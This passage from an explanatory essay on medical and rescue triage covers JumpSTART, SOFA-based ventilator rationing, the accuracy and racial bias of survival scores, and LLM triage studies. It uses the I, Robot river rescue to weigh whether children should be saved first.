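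The main difference concerns casualties who are not breathing. An adult who doesn't start breathing once the airway is open gets a black tag. If a child doesn't start breathing, the responder checks for a pulse and, if there is one, gives five rescue breaths. A child who then starts breathing gets a red tag. A child who doesn't, or who has no pulse, gets a black tag.

Children get this second chance for a medical reason, not because adults matter less. Injured children are more likely than adults to stop breathing while their heart is still beating, and a few rescue breaths can be enough to start them breathing again. An adult who has stopped breathing after a serious injury is much less likely to respond. The extra step takes a few seconds and can greatly improve a child's chance of survival, so a rule that gave all lives equal weight could include it.

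The other changes do not consistently favour children either. Young children normally breathe faster than adults, so JumpSTART replaces START's limit of 30 breaths a minute with a range of 15 to 45. A four-year-old taking 40 breaths a minute would get a red tag under START, but gets a yellow tag under JumpSTART if the pulse and alertness are normal, and so must wait longer.

JumpSTART does call for staff to examine infants first among the casualties in the green area, because somebody has carried them there and they could be badly hurt. Adults reach the area by walking, which shows that their injuries are probably minor.

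Once casualties are tagged, a child with a red tag has no priority over an adult with one. JumpSTART therefore does not support Spooner's view that the robot should have gone to the girl because she was a child. A protocol that prioritised children would need a further rule, such as choosing the child when two casualties have the same colour tag.

### From organ failure to a ventilator

Crisis standards of care apply when a hospital has too few ventilators or intensive-care beds for everyone who needs them. Many of these standards rely on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. Intensive-care specialists devised it in the 1990s to describe how ill their patients were, not to choose between them. Doctors score each of six organ systems from 0 (normal function) to 4 (severe failure), for a total of 0 to 24. For example, a platelet count below 100,000 per microlitre of blood scores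 2 points, and one below 20,000 scores 4.

Suppose three invented patients, Dana, Elif and Frank, need a ventilator to survive.

| Organ system | What doctors measure | Dana | Elif | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood, relative to the oxygen supplied | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Blood clotting | Platelet count | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Liver | Bilirubin, a waste product | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circulation | Blood pressure, and the drugs needed to maintain it | 1 | 3 | 4 |
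| Brain | Alertness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, a waste product, or urine output | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **6** | **10** | **14** |

New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines use a patient's total score to set their priority for a ventilator. Doctors first exclude patients with certain conditions that make early death very likely even with a ventilator. They then sort the remaining patients by colour. Patients who score 7 or less are red and have the highest priority, those who score 8 to 11 are yellow, and those who score above 11 are blue. Patients who do not need a ventilator are green.

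Dana therefore gets the first ventilator, Elif gets the second, and Frank gets one only if the shortage eases. If two patients have the same colour, the hospital chooses between them at random. Doctors repeat the assessment after 48 and 120 hours, and a patient who is getting worse may lose the ventilator to someone else.

An emergency department would treat these three patients in the opposite order. Frank is the sickest, so he would go first if everyone could eventually have a ventilator. When there are too few, he goes last because he is the most likely to die even with one. A red tag under START marks someone in immediate danger, but in New York red marks only those in danger who have the best prospects. Software that carried a colour over from one system to the other could get the order backwards.

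Ranking patients by SOFA score roughly maximizes expected survival, as long as the green category removes everyone who can manage without a ventilator. The score predicts death imperfectly, which limits how well the ranking works.

The ranking also depends on where officials put the boundaries between score bands. New York would choose a patient with a score of 7 over one with 8, but would draw lots between patients with scores of 1 and 7. A model policy that the University of Pittsburgh published in 2020 puts scores of 6, 7 and 8 in one band, so its SOFA component would not separate the patients with 7 and 8.

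### Rules for wars and disasters

Humanitarian rules tend to put urgency first. In 1965, the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted impartiality as a fundamental principle. It forbids discrimination by nationality, race, religion, class or politics, and requires staff to give "priority to the most urgent cases of distress". Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick soldiers, is stricter about the order of care: "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment".

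Larrey would have recognized both rules. They exclude priority by rank or nationality, and on a plain reading Article 12 also excludes treating the lightly wounded first so that they can fight again. But Iserson and Moskop cite an example of that military practice from 1958, a NATO surgical handbook that still began its list of triage categories with the slightly injured who could return to service.

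Neither text mentions the chance that treatment will succeed. If two soldiers will die within the hour without surgery, and a surgeon could probably save one but almost certainly not the other, their cases are equally urgent. One could argue that a treatment's likely failure is a medical reason to treat a patient second, but the word "urgent" is not enough to decide this.

The WMA's *Statement on Medical Ethics during Public Health Emergencies* (2023) is more explicit about when the order should change. Under the statement, doctors should ordinarily give priority to the patients with the greatest need, as long as treatment can benefit them. In extreme shortages, they may pass over some patients because others are more likely to benefit or because doing so can save more people. The WMA does not specify how severe a shortage must be before doctors make this switch.

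That leaves a difficult judgment to whoever is in charge, because the supply of care may change by the hour. A crew can start with the sickest casualty and still reach the others in time if more ambulances are ten minutes away, but several people may die if it does the same when no help is coming until the next day. The robot in the river faced the second kind of shortage, since anyone it left behind would drown before it could return.

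Staff sometimes have to reverse the order for practical reasons. Iserson and Moskop note that when a disaster strikes a hospital, staff may have to evacuate walking patients first and those who depend on intensive care last, although the sickest patients normally get the most attention.

After the earthquake of January 2010 wrecked many of Haiti's hospitals, the Israeli army opened a field hospital there with about 60 beds and treated more than 1,100 people in ten days. Ofer Merin and colleagues, who worked at the hospital, described their approach in the *New England Journal of Medicine* later that year. Before admitting a patient, they considered how urgent the condition was, whether the hospital had the resources to treat it, and whether the patient would survive with treatment.

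A patient close to death ranks high on urgency but often low on the chance of being saved, so the three considerations can conflict. The available resources decided some cases. The hospital had no neurosurgeons, so staff referred people with brain injuries elsewhere, however urgently they needed care. The staff had no formula for the hardest cases. They convened small committees of senior doctors so that no doctor had to decide alone.

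## How accurate are survival predictions, and whom do the errors harm?

The doctors at the Haitian field hospital had to judge whether each patient would survive with treatment, as anyone who ranks patients by prognosis must. The robot in the river estimated survival odds to the nearest percentage point. A predictor can rank people in the wrong order, or rank them correctly but give them the wrong percentages.

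### Order and percentages

Researchers usually use the AUC to measure how well a predictor ranks patients by risk. The AUC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the bad outcome than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. A predictor's percentages are well calibrated if, among all the people it gives a 45% chance of survival, about 45% survive, and likewise for other percentages.

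Suppose 200 people are trapped in sinking cars and rescuers try to save every one of them. Of the 100 in shallow water, 45 survive. Of the 100 in deep water, 11 do. Three invented predictors estimate each person's chance of survival:

| | Shallow water | Deep water | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual survivors | 45 of 100 | 11 of 100 | |
| Predictor A | 45% | 11% | 0.71 |
| Predictor B | 90% | 80% | 0.71 |
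| Predictor C | 28% | 28% | 0.50 |

Pairing each of the 144 people who died with each of the 56 who survived gives 8,064 pairs. A and B both order 4,005 of these pairs correctly and 605 wrongly. They give both people the same figure in the other 3,454, which count as half right. Their AUCs are therefore identical, although B's percentages are badly wrong. C gets the overall survival rate right but doesn't distinguish between individuals.

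The AUC depends only on how a predictor ranks people, so changing the percentages without changing their order leaves it the same. Even an AUC of 0.99 can only suggest that one person probably has a better chance of survival than another, but it cannot show that their chances are 45% and 11%.

If a robot can save only one of two people who would both die without help, it only needs to know who is more likely to survive with help. But it needs accurate percentages to choose between a car with one person in shallow water and a car with two people in deep water. B's figures give 0.9 expected survivors for the first car and 1.6 for the second, so the robot would go to the second, but the true figures are 0.45 and 0.22. The percentages also matter when the robot has to subtract a person's chance of surviving without help from their chance with it, or decide whether two chances are close enough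 for a coin toss.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right for any individual. Perhaps 50 of the people in deep water had a 20% chance of survival because their windows had held, and the other 50 had a 2% chance. A's figure of 11% would match the group's survival rate but be wrong for every person in it. "Sarah has an 11% chance" means that about 11% of people survive when they resemble her in the ways the robot can measure.

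### SOFA in the pandemic

A survey of 26 American hospital policies for allocating ventilators found that 20 used the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. In a 2021 *JAMA* study, Robert Raschke and colleagues tested the score on 675 adults with COVID-19 pneumonia who went on a ventilator in 2020. Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reports that the score had an AUC of 0.59. Age alone was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.66.

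This may be because most of the patients had badly failing lungs and little else wrong. Lung scores were 3 or 4 for 83.5% of them, while more than nine in ten scored 0 or 1 for blood clotting, circulation and liver. A score that counts failing organs can't do much to distinguish between patients when nearly all of them have the same organ failing.

SOFA predicts death better in some groups of patients than in others. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* also found that it predicted poorly in COVID-19 patients, but in other intensive-care patients SOFA had an AUC of 0.735 and age only 0.628. Hospitals had taken a score that works tolerably for one mix of patients and planned to use it on another.

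SOFA's predicted risks of death were further off than its ranking of patients by risk. Raschke, Rangan and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)*, studied 2,440 patients about to go on a ventilator. Based on earlier research on SOFA, the typical patient had an 18% risk of death, but 65% of patients in the half of the sample used for testing died or went to a hospice after doctors took them off the ventilator.

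The team built a new score, C-TIME, from eleven facts such as age, kidney function and days already spent on oxygen support. It had an AUC of 0.75, and its predicted risks matched the observed death rates. Of the 141 patients with a predicted risk of death of at least 90%, 13 survived. That is consistent with the score, which implies that about one in ten such patients will live, a chance close to Sarah's. But a hospital that treated a 90% risk as hopeless would have let those 13 patients die.

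Hospitals did not have a much better score available either. NEJM Journal Watch describes a test of 32 published scores on 14,343 COVID-19 patients in and around Paris, in which none predicted outcomes with high accuracy.

*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025), a larger American study, tested the kind of choice that crisis standards would have required. It used the records of 7,660 patients on life support, 90% of them with COVID-19, at 22 hospitals. The study fitted its models at 12 hospitals and tested them at the other ten, where SOFA had an AUC of 0.54. New York's three colour-coded priority bands, which ignore differences between scores within a band, had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance (0.5).

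The errors also varied with age. SOFA predicted death rates of 13% for patients under 40 and 14% for those over 80, but the actual rates were 5% and 31%. A hospital that relied on the score would have judged a typical patient of 30 and a typical patient of 85 almost equally likely to survive, when the younger one was far more likely to live. Adding age to the score raised the AUC to a modest 0.62 and brought the predictions close to the actual death rates. A hospital that used age in this way would be counting it only as evidence about survival, not as a reason in itself to give priority to the young.

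### Equal scores, unequal risks

In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) asked whether a given SOFA score indicates the same risk of death for Black and white patients. They examined about 112,000 American intensive care stays from 2014 and 2015. The median score was 4 in both groups, but Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same score. In the top band of a Pennsylvania priority system, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died.

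This gap harms Black patients because the score makes some of them look sicker than they are. Miller and colleagues calculated how far hospitals would have to relax the cut-offs for Black patients for the two groups admitted to care to have the same death rate. In a severe shortage, when only the top band receives care, the change would have admitted another 2,601 Black patients, or 15.6% of the total. In a mild shortage, it would have moved up 2.3%.

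One likely cause is the kidney part of the score, which relies on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Black patients have higher average creatinine levels than white patients whose kidneys work equally well, so they can receive points for kidney failure they don't have. Age is another likely cause, because the Black patients were about eight years younger on average and SOFA ignores age. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

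*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that all three scores it tested predicted too many deaths, and that the excess was particularly large for Black and Hispanic patients. Checking the AUC separately for each group would not have revealed this problem, because the paper found no systematic pattern in how well the scores ordered patients within each ethnic group. A score can order patients correctly within each group and still rank a Black patient and a white patient in the wrong order when both need the same bed.

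The evidence on who would have lost out is more mixed. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* looked at 498 adults whom hospitals had scored during a COVID-19 surge in case they had to ration care. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest priority group. This alone doesn't prove the scores were wrong, since those patients might have been less likely to survive. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* is more suggestive of error, because Black COVID-19 patients had higher SOFA scores without a significant difference in deaths.

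But *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) got the opposite result when it simulated ventilator shortages with 3,707 real admissions in Rochester, New York. White patients were older and had somewhat higher SOFA scores, so the protocols gave more ventilators to Black and Hispanic patients. Which group a score disadvantages seems to depend partly on who is ill, so a hospital would have to check the score against its own patients, preferably before the shortage.

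### AI triage in the emergency department

Machine-learning tools use more information than SOFA and seem to rank patients better. In the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. They could combine the results of four, in which the tools predicted which adults in emergency departments would deteriorate or need critical care. The pooled AUC was 0.874. They would expect a new study of the same kind to find an AUC between about 0.80 and 0.92.

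Four studies also compared an AI tool with a conventional method, and the AI's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher. That is a real advantage, and conventional methods have serious faults of their own. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than white women to get too low a priority.

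Still, a hospital needs to know much more than a pooled AUC from four studies. Many of the studies reported too little about calibration, and few tested their tool outside the hospitals that supplied the data. SOFA's record in the pandemic shows how much accuracy can depend on which patients are scored. Only two studies covered children, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.99, so the review offers little evidence of how well a machine would assess a child like Sarah.

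A hospital also has to choose the level of risk at which a tool raises the alarm, and the AUC doesn't determine that level. Ashour and El-Banna projected that in 10,000 emergency visits, AI triage could catch 12 to 38 critical illnesses that staff would otherwise miss, while raising 45 to 120 extra false alarms. These projections rest on assumed conditions, and nobody has yet counted such patients. In an ordinary emergency department, the trade-off looks worthwhile if a false alarm only means that a nurse checks someone sooner, but in a disaster, each false alarm could take the only free doctor away from another patient.

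These tools also don't predict how much rescue would improve a patient's chance of survival. Suppose two patients each have a 60% risk of needing intensive care. One is having a severe asthma attack, which prompt treatment will probably stop. The other has advanced liver failure and will probably die even with treatment. A tool could correctly give both the same figure, although treatment would improve the asthma patient's chance of survival much more.

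Estimating the survival gain is hard because hospital records show each patient's outcome with treatment or without it, but not both. A high risk of deterioration is therefore not enough to decide who gets the last ventilator.

### One detail in a patient's record

Language models can work directly from nurses' and doctors' notes, and their output can also depend on how staff describe a patient. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues that used emergency records from two academic hospitals, Stanford in California and Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts. The researchers paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, though only one in each pair later got worse. They then used three open-source models to choose which patient in each pair should come first.

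Given only neutral clinical information, all three models picked the patient who got worse at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked the models again. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that the experiment included 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail.

Describing the sicker patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harm in every model and at both hospitals, switching the model's choice to the healthier patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies switched the choice in up to 9.5%. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm, which is reassuring because earlier research had found racial bias in a language model's medical advice.

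Jarrett and colleagues showed that changing a patient's description moved priority away from people who really did deteriorate, whereas many tests of bias show only that the model's answer changes. Their findings are limited because the models compared two patients at a time and never ranked a full waiting room, the effects varied a good deal between models, and no hospital was using these models on the patients.

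The researchers also tested wording. Stigmatizing descriptions did more harm than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of this difference may be due to the facts described rather than the tone. One neutral version described a patient with opioid use disorder on maintenance therapy, while its stigmatizing counterpart described someone who had injected heroin that day. A careful doctor would treat those as different medical situations. A model that gives patients lower priority because they have come to hospital often is harder to defend, since people with serious chronic illness also come often.

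### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a score gives 100 patients a 10% chance of survival on a ventilator when their real chance is 30%. The hospital gives the ventilators to other people, and all 100 die, though about 30 would have lived if ventilated. Anyone who later checks the score against the records will see no survivors in this group, so the score will seem to have slightly overestimated their chances. A new model trained on the same records would put the chance of survival for similar patients near zero.

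The hospital would have discovered the opposite mistake. If the score had given these patients a 50% chance of survival, the hospital might have treated them, watched 70 of them die and realized that the score was wrong. Rationing therefore tends to correct predictions that are too optimistic about a group and preserve those that are too pessimistic. If SOFA overstates the risk for Black patients and hospitals then turn them away, the deaths that follow will seem to justify the score.

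Excluding untreated patients from the data removes the false confirmation, but researchers then have no evidence about the people the score ranked lowest.

A milder form of this can occur without rationing. Raschke and colleagues offer C-TIME to help with end-of-life decisions, and they count a patient as having died if doctors remove the ventilator and the patient goes to a hospice. If families and doctors stop treatment partly because of a bad score, the score's prediction will look correct in later data. The patients might have died anyway, but no one could tell from the records.

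The best evidence comes from times and places where hospitals treated everyone. The hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied had not run out of ventilators. Miller and colleagues used records from before the pandemic, so they could see what happened to patients whom New York's rules would have ranked last. About half of them survived. The rules would also have ranked Frank, the invented patient with a SOFA score of 14, last.

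Even these records contain some decisions to limit treatment, and doctors and families had made more of them for white patients. That could have explained why white patients died more often at the same score. To check, Miller and colleagues looked only at patients who had received full treatment, and the racial gap remained.

During a real shortage, a hospital could keep testing its survival score by treating a few low-ranked patients chosen at random, though more people would die if the score was right. A robot has the same problem, because if it never goes to the person with an 11% chance of survival, it will never collect the data needed to check that estimate.

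### How large a difference should decide?

If two people will both die without help, and with help one has a chance *p* of surviving and the other a smaller chance *q*, helping the first saves *p* lives on average. Tossing a coin to choose between them saves (*p* + *q*)/2. Helping the person with better odds therefore saves an average of (*p* − *q*)/2 more lives per choice than tossing a coin. The difference is 17 lives in every 100 crashes for Spooner and Sarah, and one life in every 100 choices for patients with chances of 51% and 49%.

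A rule that maximizes expected survival acts on any difference in predicted survival, however small, because a difference of one percentage point still means one more life saved per 100 decisions. Random errors in the estimates don't change this much, since a noisy estimate still does slightly better than chance. Errors that consistently affect the same kind of patient are more serious. SOFA put the risk of death for patients under 40 only one percentage point below the risk for those over 80, but the actual gap was 26 points. With a 25-point error between two kinds of patient, a predicted difference of five or ten points might favor the wrong patient.

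An error that affects all patients equally does less damage. SOFA predicted that 18% of one group of patients would die, and 65% did. That error was far bigger, but if it had applied equally to every patient in the group, it would not have changed their ranking.

The gains from ranking can also be small in practice. When Herington and colleagues simulated one ventilator for every two patients, New York's bands saved about 13 more lives per 1,000 patients than a lottery did. That amounts to 500 choices between two patients in which the one who gets the ventilator is, on average, about five percentage points more likely to survive with it than the other would be. Ranking by the exact SOFA score saved about 17 more lives than the lottery, and ranking by age about 29 more.

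A hospital would need a good reason to give up a benefit of thirteen lives per 1,000. But that benefit is much smaller than people might expect from a rule that can take away a patient's only chance. Two patients' survival odds rarely differ as much as Spooner's and Sarah's when most of the patients have the same disease and similar scores.

A hospital could limit the number of lives lost to fairness by drawing lots only when two patients' chances of survival differ by less than a fixed threshold. If the threshold were ten percentage points and the estimates were right, the hospital would lose at most five lives in every 100 such choices, and usually fewer. The threshold should be at least as large as the predictor's known error in comparing the kinds of patient involved. If the hospital can correct that error, as Hermsen and colleagues did by adding age, it should do so first, because a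 large threshold also ignores real differences in patients' chances.

An error as large as SOFA's 25 points would not erase Spooner's 34-point lead. The film never explains how the robot arrived at its figures, so we can't tell whether they were that reliable.

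## Should children come first?

Even if the robot's figures were right, Spooner could still argue that it should have considered Sarah's age. His chance of survival was 45% and hers was 11%, so her age would change the decision only if saving her mattered more than about 4.09 times as much as saving him.

That weight is so heavy that anyone who accepts it and adds up expected lives should also let four men die to save one girl, when each of the five would certainly live if rescued. Some people who side with Spooner about the river would probably balk at that.

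People favour the young for several reasons, and not all of them support saving Sarah over Spooner. To compare these reasons, suppose Sarah is 10, Spooner is 35, and either would live to 80 after a successful rescue.

### More years to gain

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks rescuers should count years of life saved instead of lives saved. Chappell (2020), in *"Lives" are the Wrong Measure*, points out that nobody can save a life for good, only extend it, so a rescuer who counts lives ignores how much each person would gain. In an example from Chappell (2015), *Against "Saving Lives"*, a hospital has enough of a rare drug to treat either Alice, who would then live another twenty years, or both Brian and Cody, who have cancer and would live another five years each. Treating Brian and Cody would save more lives, but Chappell would treat Alice, because she would gain twenty years and they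 would gain ten between them.

Weyma Lübbe objects to what counting life-years implies when patients' odds differ. Suppose a 60-year-old has a 70% chance of living another 20 years if treated, and no chance otherwise. The same treatment would raise a 20-year-old's chance of living another 60 years from 70% to 100%. Treating the older patient saves 0.7 lives on average and treating the younger one saves 0.3, but treating the younger one adds more expected life-years (18 versus 14). Lübbe asks why the older patient should give up a good chance of survival for someone who would probably live anyway.

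Chappell accepts this result. Chappell argues that an extra 30 percentage points in the chance of survival are worth the same to a person whether they start from 70% or from 45%, and that a 30% risk of losing sixty years is the more serious harm. The first claim is hard to fault, and it is also the reason for ranking patients by survival gain. The second assumes the disputed point that years matter more than lives.

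In the river, counting years helps Sarah, but not enough to offset Spooner's better chance of survival. Saving her would add 70 years and saving him 45, so saving her is worth about 1.6 times as much, well short of the 4.09 times needed. Expected life-years favour him by 20.3 to 7.7, and would still do so unless he were at least 63.

In *The Value of Life*, John Harris (1985) argues that counting years is unfair to people who have few left. He imagines having terminal cancer, with six months to live, and then being in an accident. If rescuers help someone else because of his cancer, the first misfortune has brought on a second. Harris argues that the rest of a person's life is equally precious to anyone who wants to live it, however long it turns out to be. He thinks it would be invidious for rescuers to shout "youngest first!" if fire trapped a class of students aged 17 to 55.

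In later work, Harris compared selecting people by life expectancy to selecting them by race or gender. Chappell replies that this confuses the worth of a person with the worth of extra years to that person. A doctor who cures one child's fatal illness before another child's sore throat does not value the second child less. Selecting by life expectancy also doesn't always favor the young, since it would put a healthy 60-year-old ahead of a 20-year-old with one year to live.

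This is a good answer to the charge that the rule treats old people as worth less, but it will not console them much, because the rule would still put others ahead of them almost every time.

### A fair share of life

If rescuers count only the years of life they would save, a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old who would each live five more years have equal priority. The "fair innings" argument, named after a cricket term, favours the 20-year-old because they have had much less of life.

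Harris puts a fair innings at 70 years. On this view, everyone below that age has an equal claim to reach it, and any years beyond it are a bonus that a person may have to give up when someone younger would otherwise die. But a 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old can use the same argument, because to her 40 years looks like a much fairer innings than 30. If her argument is accepted, the rule becomes "youngest first" at every age.

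One reply compares life to running a mile, which takes most people seven minutes. A runner given four minutes has had no fairer a trial than one given three, because neither can finish. Harris partly accepts this argument but thinks people also value each stage of life they reach. As a compromise, he puts the younger person first only if any reasonable observer would agree that the other is nearing old age and the younger one is not. This rule gives Sarah no advantage over Spooner, who is well under 70.

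The economist Alan Williams preferred a sliding scale. He wanted extra years to count for more when they go to people who will otherwise fall short of a fair innings, as *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* explains. He accepted the consequences for older people, and *One and done* quotes his call for "self-restraint by us elderly".

Whether a sliding scale would send the robot to Sarah depends on how steep it is. The last two rules in this table use invented scales, one gentle and one steep:

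| What the robot counts | Value of saving Sarah, if saving Spooner is 1 | Chance Sarah would need to match his 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | 1 | 45% |
| Years gained | 1.6 | 29% |
| Years gained, weighted by how far short of 70 the person would die | 2.7 | 17% |
| Years gained, divided by years already lived | 5.4 | 8% |

Only the steepest scale would send the robot to Sarah when her chance of survival is 11%. That scale also makes saving a one-year-old worth about 61 times as much as saving Spooner, so the robot would leave him to drown to try to save a baby with a 1% chance. A gentler scale avoids this and can still change the decision when the odds are closer. If Sarah's chance had been 20%, the third rule would have sent the robot to her.

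Few hospital guidelines for COVID-19 adopted fair innings, according to *Systemising triage*. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society did, but only for patients whom doctors had ranked similarly on clinical grounds. Spain's health ministry rejected the idea as a violation of equal human dignity.

Harris and Williams were mainly concerned with what the old should give up. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, points out that giving the old lower priority is a different policy from giving the young higher priority. Both policies put a child ahead of a 70-year-old, the kind of choice surveys often pose, but only the second puts a child ahead of a 35-year-old man.

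Davies also thinks the second policy is easier to defend. People's lives diverge as they age, so an old person may have had a worse life than someone much younger. Suppose each year of one person's life is worth 0.95 of a healthy year, and each year of another's is worth 0.6. By 57, the first has had more healthy life than the second will have by 90. A rule against the old would therefore penalize some people who have been badly off all their lives. But anyone who dies at two has had less than two healthy years, however fortunate their family, so a child who dies is always among the worst off.

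Govind Persad and Steven Joffe reply that disadvantage also shortens lives. In the United States, 78% of the people under 21 who died of COVID-19 belonged to minorities, so favouring younger patients over older ones could help the groups that injustice harms most. Davies accepts part of this argument but says that favouring the young does nothing for disadvantaged people who reach old age.

Of the fairness arguments, Davies's fits Sarah best because it is about children in particular, not just anyone younger than someone else. It supports giving her some extra weight, but Davies does not say how much, and nothing in the argument justifies a weight as high as four.

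### Why not babies first?

If people who have lived fewer years have a stronger claim to be saved, newborn babies should have the strongest claim. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, reject this conclusion. They think the death of a 20-year-old woman is worse than that of a two-month-old girl, who has not yet formed plans or begun projects that her death would cut short.

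Their alternative is the "complete lives system", which combines five principles: favour the young, favour those with a good prognosis, save the most lives, draw lots between people with roughly equal claims and, in a public health emergency, favour people who can help save others. Priority is highest between the ages of roughly 15 and 40 and lower for small children and the old. Adolescents come before infants partly because parents and teachers have invested years in them that would be wasted if they died. To avoid favouring the rich, the system counts the care and schooling that people of a given age should have had, rather than what they got.

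Persad and colleagues deny that giving younger patients priority is unfair in the way that selecting by race would be. Everyone who is 65 was once 25, so a person who loses priority at one age has had it at another. This argument works better for a system people have lived under all their lives than for one a hospital introduces when they are already 65.

This system would probably send the robot to Spooner even if he and Sarah had equal odds of survival. At 35 he is in the favoured age range, while Sarah, at 10 or 12, is slightly too young for it. Her lower odds also count against her, because the aim is for people to live complete lives, and a young person with a poor prognosis is unlikely to live one.

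Critics have said that the curve discriminates against children. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) reply in *Standing By Our Principles* that two of these critics, Samuel Kerstein and Greg Bognar, also put adolescents ahead of infants, though for a different reason. Davies reports another objection. If a complete life lasts 70 years and the goal is to maximise the number of complete lives, a doctor should give one more year to a 69-year-old instead of 49 more years to a 20-year-old. Davies doubts that supporters of the system would accept this, and suspects that they really want to favour younger people.

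The philosopher Jeff McMahan has a different explanation of why an infant's death is less bad. According to *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, how bad death is for a person depends on how much good life they lose and how strongly their memories, intentions, beliefs and character tie them to that future. A newborn has almost no such ties, so the life it loses is almost like someone else's. If its ties were a fifth as strong as an adult's, the loss of 80 years would count as only 16, less than the 45 Spooner would lose.

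McMahan mainly objects to measuring how bad a death is only by the years lost. That measure can require saving some very premature infants instead of a larger number of children around the age of 10, which McMahan calls "a terrible mistake" in *Early Death and Later Suffering*.

The philosopher John Broome objects that he can look back as an adult and judge that dying in infancy would have been a great loss to him. McMahan answers that if Broome had died in infancy, there would have been no adult to look back. McMahan adds that if an interest someone will have only if they survive were enough to make an early death a grave loss, a similar interest would count against contraception. Broome agrees with the common view that an infant's death is less bad than a young adult's, but *The Badness of Dying Early* defends it in another way.

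In *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death*, Millum tried to work out when the traits on McMahan's list appear. Children recognize themselves in a mirror at about 18 months and begin to understand that they exist over time at about three. Their lasting beliefs and memories build up into mid-childhood. But a person's investment in their own future may keep growing into middle age, and nobody knows how much weight each trait should have. Millum concludes that exact weights for each age can't yet be determined.

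The exact weights hardly matter for Sarah. At 10 she has most of the traits in question, so her death would be a far greater misfortune than a newborn's. But even if her ties to her future were at full strength, each year she lost would count for no more than one of Spooner's, so McMahan's account cannot raise her weight above the 1.6 that comes from counting years.

### A duty to protect children

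None of these reasons explains why Spooner thinks 11% is "more than enough". He sounds as if he believes adults have a duty to protect children. A mother who swims to her own child does not first compare the child's odds with a stranger's. If the robot had a duty like the mother's, it could go to Sarah without valuing her life at four times Spooner's, and its choice would not imply that it should let four men die to save her.

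It is hard to say why the robot would have such a duty. The mother's duty comes from her relationship to her child, but the robot was a stranger to both people in the river. Children depend on adults because they cannot look after themselves, but neither can a man trapped in a sinking car. If helplessness is what matters, the man and the child had equal claims to rescue.

Ordinary people who put children first often do so for reasons other than childhood itself. *Access to novel drugs and therapeutics for children and youth* reports on panels of citizens who discussed which medicines the public should pay for. Panellists overwhelmingly wanted children to come before adults. Their reasons included children's future potential and their right to "the same amount of time on this Earth as anybody else", which is the fair innings argument again.

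A special duty to children may still exist, and it would be the best defence of Spooner's view. But its supporters would need to explain why a passing stranger has this duty, and how low a child's chance of survival must fall before a rescuer may save the adult first.

### Lungs for a ten-year-old

An age rule can also work against a child. In 2013, Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old from the Philadelphia area with cystic fibrosis, had only weeks to live without a lung transplant. Patients aged 12 and over were ranked for adult lungs by a score based partly on urgency. Younger children waited for lungs from other children in the order they had joined the list, and ranked behind the older patients for adult lungs. Only 10 to 20 sets of children's lungs became available in a year, compared with about 1,700 from adults.

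Her parents called this age discrimination and went to court. On 5 June a federal judge suspended the rule for her, and a week later she received lungs from an adult. Those lungs failed within hours, and she received a second pair on 15 June. She went home in August.

The rule rested on medical concerns, not on a belief that children matter less. Adult lungs rarely fit a small child, so surgeons may have to use only part of one, which the bioethicist Arthur Caplan said lowers the chance of survival. Doctors also had little evidence about how well such operations work in young children. These were reasons to be cautious in each case, but a cut-off at the twelfth birthday is crude when surgeons can assess whether a particular child could use the lungs.

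The court's remedy had its own problem, because the judge heard from one family while nobody in court represented the patients who might otherwise have received those lungs. The transplant network then set up a temporary appeals process that let doctors request exceptions for other children under 12.

The rules now openly favour children, because the lung transplant score gives points to patients who joined the waiting list before they turned 18. OPTN (2021) proposed the score, and Lung Transplant Foundation's *Transplant Talk* (2023) gave its starting date as 9 March 2023. An earlier version, described in HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, gave 20 of its 100 points for being under 18 and up to 25 for expected survival after the transplant. Patients under 18 therefore received four-fifths of the maximum for expected survival, and the current weights keep that ratio.

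This preference is large, but other factors can still outweigh it. It also has a strict age cutoff, so a patient who joins the list at 17 gets all the points and one who joins at 18 gets none.

### "Women and children first"

Spooner says a human being would have known to save Sarah. The best-known evidence for such an instinct comes from the *Titanic*, where 70% of the women and children survived, compared with 20% of the men.

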